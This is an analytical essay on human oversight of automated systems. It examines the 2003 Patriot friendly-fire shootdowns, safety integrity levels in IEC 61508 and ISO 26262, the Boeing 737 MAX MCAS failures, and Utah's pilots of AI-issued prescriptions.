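At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The track did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed. Their missile hit the Tornado and killed its pilot, Kevin Main, and navigator, David Williams.

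The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered weapons used worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit display did not show.

The Patriot crew could check very little else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry found that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have prevented that reply too.

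Waiting to fire would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Auto GCAS, by contrast, acts only at the last moment.

Accounts differ on which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. Cummings and her co-authors attribute both 2003 losses to automatic mode, whereas the think tank CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* states that this battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator approved the launch. The British summary doesn't name the mode, but its description of a crew deciding whether to fire fits semi-automatic mode better. If CNAS is right, replacing the veto with approval would not have prevented this accident, because approval was already required.

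### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but he did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would fire automatically. The interceptor, which used its own seeker for the last part of its flight, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

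The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different, official account. According to US Central Command's summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the command centre then ordered the launch. Each unit's report made the others more confident. On either account, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because whatever misleads one Patriot radar may well mislead another.

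The standby rule was a sensible attempt to add human approval, but it left the officer mistaken about what his order would do. An Army board later recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. The ability to abort a missile is little protection if nobody realises in the few seconds after launch that it was a mistake.

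### Why most hostile labels can be false

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed part of the problem on the mix of aircraft and missiles in the sky. In 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,500 friendly flights to each missile.

The table shows how this affects a classifier that recognises every real missile and labels each friendly flight once. The error rates are invented.

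| Friendly flights labelled hostile | False labels | True labels | Share of hostile labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

A classifier that correctly identified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights would therefore be wrong four times out of five when it reported a missile. False missile reports outnumber true ones once the error rate on friendly flights passes 9 in 41,000, or about one in 4,600. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six more Iraqi missiles that Patriots did not fire at because of where the missiles were expected to land. Including them raises that threshold only to about one in 2,700.

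In a battle with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same classifier would produce one false label for every 1,000 true ones. The Defense Science Board observed that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks of that kind. A change in the proportion of missiles to friendly flights is a form of distribution shift that tests can easily miss, because the classifier still handles each type of object as well as before.

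The figures for anti-radiation missiles may be even worse. The Defense Science Board's summary doesn't record any Iraqi attack with one. If Iraq fired none, every target labeled as an anti-radiation missile was mislabeled, however accurate the software was.

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, which was one for every 20,500 sorties but two of the Patriots' 11 engagements. The error rate per observation was much lower than either, because some 60 batteries could each observe the same aircraft, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. The Army would need about three million independent trials without an error to show that a classifier errs less than once in a million observations.

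A second, independent check is a more practical way to reduce false labels. Suppose the flight-profile criteria wrongly match one friendly flight in 1,000, which gives 41 false labels. If a hostile label also requires no transponder reply, and one friendly transponder in ten fails to answer, the number falls to about four. If one in 100 fails, the expected number is 0.4, and 96 per cent of hostile labels are correct. The encrypted IFF system was therefore crucial, but the Defense Science Board found that it had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises.

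### When a veto is real

The criteria conflicted in this case. The short time window favored letting the machine fire, but the irreversible harm of a mistake and the poor reliability of identification in crowded airspace weighed against it. Giving a person a veto preserves the machine's speed, but that person can prevent a mistake only if they can find out enough in the time allowed to recognize it.

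The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could find out almost nothing about it. Their main check was the IFF signal, but the software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile. An operator who has only the machine's evidence and conclusion has little basis for disagreeing. Extra time helps only if it brings new evidence, such as an answer from headquarters or a change in the aircraft's path. Fifteen seconds would rarely be enough to get an answer from headquarters, particularly through another battery's radio.

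The crew knew that friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, information the software apparently did not use. Someone trained to think about base rates might have doubted the label for that reason alone. The British inquiry found that training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. Cummings and colleagues quote a 2003 Army document that describes soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

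An operator must also know that the veto period has begun, as the F/A-18 case shows, and be alert enough to use it. The general whose questions led to the Army's human-factors study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", an extreme form of the out-of-the-loop problem. Even an alert operator needs independent evidence and must be willing to veto.

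CNAS's case for human control is stronger over a longer period. A person who can't judge a single track in 15 seconds may still notice that the system has started shooting down friendly aircraft, and switch it off. A fully autonomous battery might repeat the same mistake until it ran out of missiles. This is a good reason to have people monitor a whole group of batteries, but some aircraft will be lost before they intervene. The first loss in 2003 led commanders to intervene, but the second still happened ten days later.

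### When the missile is real

Slower engagement can also cause deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Because commanders feared chemical warheads, they had wanted to intercept the missiles at high altitude, which limits how long a crew can wait. Despite his criticisms, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large salvo, because operators who tried to check each missile could be overwhelmed.

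The threshold rule for the pump alarm shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose shooting down a friendly aircraft kills two people, while a ballistic missile that gets through kills 50 on average. If every interceptor hits, firing has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 2/52, or about 4 per cent. Even the classifier that is wrong four times out of five exceeds that threshold. Over the whole war it would kill 82 airmen and save 450 people on the ground.

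No air force would willingly fly under such a system, and pilots might shoot back at it. Soon after the Tornado was lost, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft. The threshold also depends on the type of threat. If an anti-radiation missile would kill two members of a battery's crew, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, which makes the case for firing on a doubtful label much weaker.

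After the second loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved the launch. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to get permission. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested in an attack.

Giving the decision to a person doesn't prevent misidentification either. In March 2026, three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles.

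Separate rules for each type of threat are a reasonable response. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes Army rules that let crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but treat aircraft and cruise missiles differently because they move more slowly. Such rules could have protected the Tornado, but probably not the F/A-18, which was shot down in response to a supposed ballistic missile.

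### Remedies and present US policy

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and sharing radar data so that a battery would no longer be "very much alone". It also wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the British recommendations.

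The US Army added oversight to its chain of command and began teaching crews to question the system's labels. Hawley wrote that by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches.

The US Department of Defense's current policy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for leaving that phrase as ambiguous as it was in the 2012 version. Hawley's experience suggests that the ambiguity matters. He writes that officials would treat an older requirement for "positive human control" as satisfied by little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

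In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed draft defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let operators supervise and intervene, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and give controllers adequate monitoring data. The Patriot crews of 2003 could already supervise and intervene, so the data requirement is the most relevant to their problem. That requirement would help only if "adequate" included information from outside the battery. The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

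## Integrity levels, emergency braking and the Boeing 737 MAX

Realistic tests can expose a confusing display or a badly trained crew, but they can't show that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 100 million hours. Some failures in railways, chemical plants, cars and airliners need to be about that rare. Safety standards in these industries therefore grade a function by what would happen if it failed. This grade, called the *integrity level*, determines how rigorously engineers must design, build and check the function.

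Engineers call this field *functional safety*. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly (quoted in Rausand, *System Reliability Theory*). A fence around a metal press protects people simply by being there, but a light beam that stops the press when a hand comes near has to work to protect them. Engineers therefore have to specify both what the beam must do and how likely it must be to do it.

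### The IEC 61508 levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of dangerous failure rates listed in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. The bands limit dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use, and the chance of failing when needed for functions used no more than about once a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failing when needed |
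|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year, and the owner can tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. An automatic relief system may then fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. If the operators already stop nine in ten of these pressure rises by hand, the system may fail once in 500 demands, and SIL 2 is enough. This saves the owner money, but the risk of an explosion stays within the limit only if the operators do stop nine in ten.

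### How ISO 26262 grades a car's functions

ISO 26262 applies this approach to road vehicles and makes the human contribution explicit. An assessor assigns three classes to a malfunction in a particular driving situation.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
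| 2 | Severe injuries, survival likely | Uncommon situation | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Deaths, or injuries people may not survive | Fairly common situation | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Part of most drives | – |

The sum of the class numbers determines the grade. A sum of 10 gives D, the strictest grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. This rule matches all 36 combinations in the standard's grid, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces.

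Adding class numbers works because the classes are roughly logarithmic. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, one class of exposure or controllability differs from the next by about a factor of ten, so adding the numbers amounts to multiplying probabilities. The method is a coarse version of the expected-loss formula for the pump alarm. It also contains a value judgement, since moving from a severe injury to a likely death counts the same as making the event ten times as frequent.

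### Emergency braking with full and limited authority

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when its sensors predict a collision and the driver hasn't reacted. The grades below for its failures are illustrative. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives a fuller method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion.

A car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, with another car one second, or 33 metres, behind it. The system wrongly brakes at 9 metres per second squared, close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, and by then the car in front is 49 km/h slower. Even if the driver behind then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at that difference in speed. People may die (S3), close traffic is part of most motorway drives (E4), and the driver behind can do very little (C3). These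 ratings add up to 10, so the function needs grade D.

Now suppose the system can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, for no more than one second. A false alarm slows the car by 11 km/h. When the driver behind reacts, the gap is still about 30 metres, and light braking is enough.

| Malfunction | S | E | C | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted full braking | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
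| Unwanted limited braking | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | None |
| Unwanted limited braking, cautious assessor | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |
| No braking in an emergency | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | A |

The sensors and software could be identical in every row. The integrity level for unwanted braking falls from D to B or lower because the machine can do less, not because it makes fewer mistakes.

A designer who limits the braking to get the lower grade accepts more harm in real emergencies to make false alarms less dangerous. If the car is heading for a stationary queue at 50 km/h, a second of limited braking slows it to 39 km/h, while a second of full braking would slow it to 18 km/h.

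Whatever enforces the limit also needs grade D, because if it fails, the car can brake at full force again. The limiter is still worth adding, because it only has to compare the braking force and a timer with two fixed numbers, while the braking software has to distinguish a lorry from a bridge. The two must be independent, because if they shared a processor, one fault could both cause the unwanted braking and disable the limiter.

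The result depends on the assessor's judgement. Electronic Design notes that exposure to black ice on a bridge differs between Florida and Manitoba. An assessor can also lower the grade by defining situations narrowly. Combinations such as "motorway, wet road, car within half a second" are each rare, but together they may cover a good part of every journey.

### What controllability measures

Controllability is a person's ability to recover after the machine has gone wrong. It combines reversibility with the time available, since an error that takes ten seconds to undo is uncontrollable if the person has only two seconds to act.

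Controllability also depends on the level of automation. Suppose a lane-keeping system sometimes steers gently towards the next lane. A driver holding the wheel can easily resist, so the fault is rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C1 for controllability. These add up to 8, which is grade B. If the manufacturer tells drivers that they may read a book, few of them will look up in time. Controllability becomes C3 and the grade rises to D, although the steering software hasn't changed. Parasuraman and colleagues' condition for relying on a human backup applies here too.

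Controllability can at least be measured. If 29 randomly chosen drivers all recover from a malfunction in a simulator, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of drivers would. To be equally confident that at least 99 per cent would, it needs 299 drivers who all recover. The drivers must not know that a malfunction is coming, and the simulator has to reproduce everything that would happen in the car, including the other alarms.

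### Why testing can't support the highest grades

The machine's own failure rate is much harder to establish at the highest integrity levels. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy with that failure rate would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

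Ten thousand copies of a system would have to run continuously for about 34 years without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets even the looser target of one failure in a billion hours. A clinical trial, by contrast, can estimate an error rate of a few per cent from hundreds or thousands of cases.

Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of avoiding the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target. But the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

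The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs every second. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the combined system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The Patriot units shared a failure in a similar way when they all mistook the same jet for a missile.

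More testing can't establish whether versions of very reliable software fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared failures, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

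Slow systems are an exception. If a program takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. The tester must still know the right answer to every input, and the test inputs must resemble those the program receives in use. Brakes and flight controls don't qualify because they take new inputs many times a second.

Engineers therefore support the highest integrity levels mainly with evidence about process and design. They trace each requirement to the code, have independent people review it, analyse the effects of every single failure, and add redundant parts. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*,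 concludes that one can justify only relatively modest claims of reliability on scientific grounds.

A SIL 4 certificate is good evidence that competent people looked hard for mistakes, but it does not validate the system's reliability, because nobody has observed the failure rate listed for that level.

### How Boeing graded MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when it was already flying nose-high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

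KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry into the first MAX crash, applies aviation's own failure grades to MCAS. A *major* failure is allowed once in 100,000 flight hours, a *hazardous* one once in ten million and a *catastrophic* one once in a billion. The analyst assumes what the pilots will do and then judges how bad the result would be, rather than grading controllability separately.

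In 2012 Boeing used a flight simulator to assess an unwanted MCAS movement of 0.6 degrees, then the most the system could command, and graded the failure as major. In 2016, flight tests showed that the system needed more power at low speed. Boeing raised the limit fourfold, to 2.5 degrees out of a possible 4.2, but the failure was still graded as major.

Boeing reasoned that the failure was worst at high speed, where the limit had barely changed. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of whether anyone tested the larger movement. It reports Boeing's explanation that a simulator evaluation rated the low-speed case as minor, but its own analysis concludes that the tests never let the stabiliser move 2.5 degrees. In either case, Boeing did not test repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed these and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots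 would fully correct each movement. Two uncorrected movements were enough to push the stabiliser to its limit.

A hazardous grade would have required a formal analysis of single faults, which KNKT thinks could have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

KNKT's figures show how much depended on the failure's severity grade. Earlier 737s had 25 false stall warnings in more than 240 million flight hours, most of them from faulty angle-of-attack sensors. That is about one per ten million hours, which easily meets the limit for a major failure and is close to the limit for a hazardous one, but is about 100 times too frequent for a catastrophic one. For the single sensor to be acceptable, pilots would have needed to recover in about 99 cases out of 100.

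### What the pilots did

Boeing assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted movement, respond within three seconds, trim the aircraft back to balance and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. But from March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it worked in the background and the crew did not control it. The FAA agreed, so pilots were not told about MCAS, although Boeing relied on them to respond if it malfunctioned.

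The simulator tests made recovery look easier than it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing simulated the stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. A real fault would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and display messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

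On 28 October 2018 MCAS activated repeatedly on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta because a replacement angle-of-attack sensor, which engineers had just fitted, read about 21 degrees too high. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and the captain switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS. The crew had taken 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to find this solution. They landed safely, but the captain's written report left out the runaway stabiliser and the switches he had used.

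A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. The captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, much as Boeing had assumed, but he used the electric trim only after MCAS had pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The trim switch stopped each movement, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released it. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control until he handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The force needed on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

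Each automated movement on the 737 MAX was easy to reverse, but the system repeated the error faster than the crew could understand it. A designer who assesses reversibility one error at a time will miss this kind of failure.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for the fault while Boeing worked on the software. The order left MCAS's authority unchanged and again relied on crews to handle the fault. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. According to the NTSB, which drew on the preliminary Ethiopian report, the crew discussed the correct cutout switches and appear to have used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The switches appear from the data to have been on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

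The crew recovered on only one of the three flights that the NTSB examined, and they had a third pilot's help. Three flights are too few to estimate a recovery rate, but this result is very hard to reconcile with a rate of 99 in 100.

Training and maintenance mattered too. KNKT found that the first officer on flight 610 had a record of difficulty handling aircraft, and that the repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor. These findings don't justify Boeing's assumption, because an assumption about pilots in general has to hold for weaker pilots, and MCAS's grade already allowed for faulty sensors.

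Oversight also failed. After the 2016 change, Boeing described the larger authority to the FAA's flight-test staff but did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore not have known about the change. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. A report summarised by the Congressional Research Service (2020) also blamed pressure over schedule, cost and production.

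### The redesign

The FAA (2020) kept the MAX grounded for more than 20 months and required changes to almost every part of this chain.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | The software uses both sensors |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It activates once per high-angle event |
| Repeated movements could exceed what the pilots could counter with the column | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough control |
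| Safety depended on how quickly pilots responded | Safe flight doesn't depend on a timely response |

The last change is the most important because it removes the untested assumption. The review also found another, extremely unlikely computer failure that required the pilots to respond quickly. Boeing added a monitor that detects this failure and shuts off the faulty commands.

Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes the few changes to MCAS that were needed to make a false activation harmless. Limits on the system's authority and repetition reduce the harm from a false activation, as limited braking does for the car. If the two sensors disagree, MCAS switches off, which does little harm because the aircraft can fly without it. The FAA also required better training and eight new or revised procedures, but these now supplement the design. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service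 Report* (2021) describes a separate European review of the design, so the aircraft's return did not depend on the FAA's judgement alone.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could set off when predicting how pilots will respond, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing such predictions. A joint FAA-industry study had pointed out in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how often people would make mistakes with a particular design.

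### What the standards do about machine learning

Machine learning weakens the process evidence that the highest integrity levels depend on. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and engineers can't trace the millions of learned values in a network that recognises pedestrians back to a requirement, as they can with a limiter's two fixed numbers.

Such a network can also cause harm without malfunctioning, for example by braking for a shadow. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so the car industry has a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise because a function's specification or performance isn't good enough.

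ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies to industry more generally. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives more specific guidance for AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

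A successor to TR 5469, the TS 22440 series, is in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Putting a conventional safety function around the AI is the most convincing of these approaches for dangerous equipment, because the strictest requirements then fall on a part that engineers can analyse. It works only where someone can define a safe limit in advance, which is easy for braking force but not for a medical diagnosis.

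### Should integrity levels decide how much a machine may do?

An integrity level sets how much rigour a function needs, but not whether a person should approve its actions. An airbag that inflates at the wrong moment can kill the driver, which is a reason to build it very carefully, but asking the driver to approve each inflation would make it useless. A wrongly refused loan injures nobody and has no severity class in ISO 26262, but the applicant may have a good claim to a human decision. Some governments instead grade automated decisions by their impact and base human involvement on the grade.

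A rule that every grade D function needs human approval could make systems less safe. A manufacturer could add a supervisor who can't intervene in practice, claim that the supervisor makes failures easy to control, and build the machine to grade B instead of D. The 737 MAX had much the same problem. It is safer to grade the function as though nobody could recover from a failure, and lower the grade only after ordinary users have recovered in realistic tests.

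The grades also leave out the harm that a function prevents. If a manufacturer drops emergency braking because grade D is too expensive, people will die in crashes that the system would have prevented. An expected-value comparison would include those deaths.

The grades also don't account for how many copies of a system are in use. For grade D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. If 100 million cars each run for 300 hours a year, a function that just meets the target will fail about 300 times a year across all the cars. That may be acceptable for independent hardware faults, but a software mistake is in every car that runs the software.

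Integrity levels are more useful for deciding how much authority the available evidence justifies giving a machine. Suppose 100 test cars each drive 300 hours without any unwanted braking. Those 30,000 hours are evidence that unwanted braking happens less than about once every 10,000 hours. That is far too weak to justify full braking on a motorway, but it may be enough for gentle braking that nearly every driver can handle. The manufacturer could release the limited version and raise the limit as evidence accumulates, provided it repeats the whole assessment each time, which Boeing did not do when it raised the limit on MCAS.

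## Medical AI in Utah and Sweden

Utah is widening the authority of medical AI in much the same way. At first, doctors must approve each prescription the AI proposes before it is issued. Once the AI has handled enough patients, it issues prescriptions itself and doctors review them afterwards, checking all of them initially and later only a sample.

The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs these pilots. The office can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the profession's regulator agrees, and it can end the arrangement at any time. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

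### Acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot, by Nolla Health, goes furthest because the AI starts a treatment instead of continuing one a doctor chose. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

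ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | – |

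To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI must also never have missed a "hard stop", a fixed rule that blocks it from treating certain patients. These patients include anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

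The AI can prescribe only low-risk drugs that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, which limits the harm a wrong prescription can do. The office says it is less willing to test an AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Acne fits that rule well because a patient whose skin becomes sore can stop using the cream. Mistaking another condition for acne would be a worse error, and the short list of drugs doesn't protect against it, because the harm comes from the delay in treating the real condition.

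### Renewing existing prescriptions

Utah's first prescribing pilot, by the company Doctronic, went live around the start of 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient photographs the pill bottle or label, and the AI checks the photo against pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and whether the drug still works. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician.

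The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the original terms, signed in October 2025. Physicians would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, review every decision after it was made for the next 1,000, and then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Doctronic had to measure how often physicians agreed with the AI, but the terms set no minimum rate.

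A physician still had to approve every renewal when Fortune (2026) introduced the pilot with the words "no doctor required", which described the pilot's goal.

In roughly the first three months, nobody reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

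Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

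The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second look at only the disputed cases can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If two physicians each refused 9 per cent of renewals at random, at least one of them would approve 99 per cent. The 91 per cent figure is fairer, and it is below the 95 per cent that Nolla has to reach. The remaining 9 per cent is not an error rate, though, because a physician who wants more information has not found a mistake. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the state has since begun an independent review.

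### The physicians' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without that decision may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

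The state refused to suspend the pilot the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. These are good reasons not to suspend it immediately, but they do little to address the worry about later phases, in which no physician would approve a renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

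In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians objected to letting an AI renew prescriptions independently. It argued that agreement with physicians does not by itself establish that the AI is safe to use alone. A refill request can also be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

The board's example shows that agreement rates can miss harm that comes from a series of renewals with no reassessment of the patient. Physicians who look at each renewal separately may reasonably approve every one. Utah's main protection is a limit on how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician. How well that works depends on how low the limit is, which the agreement leaves to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

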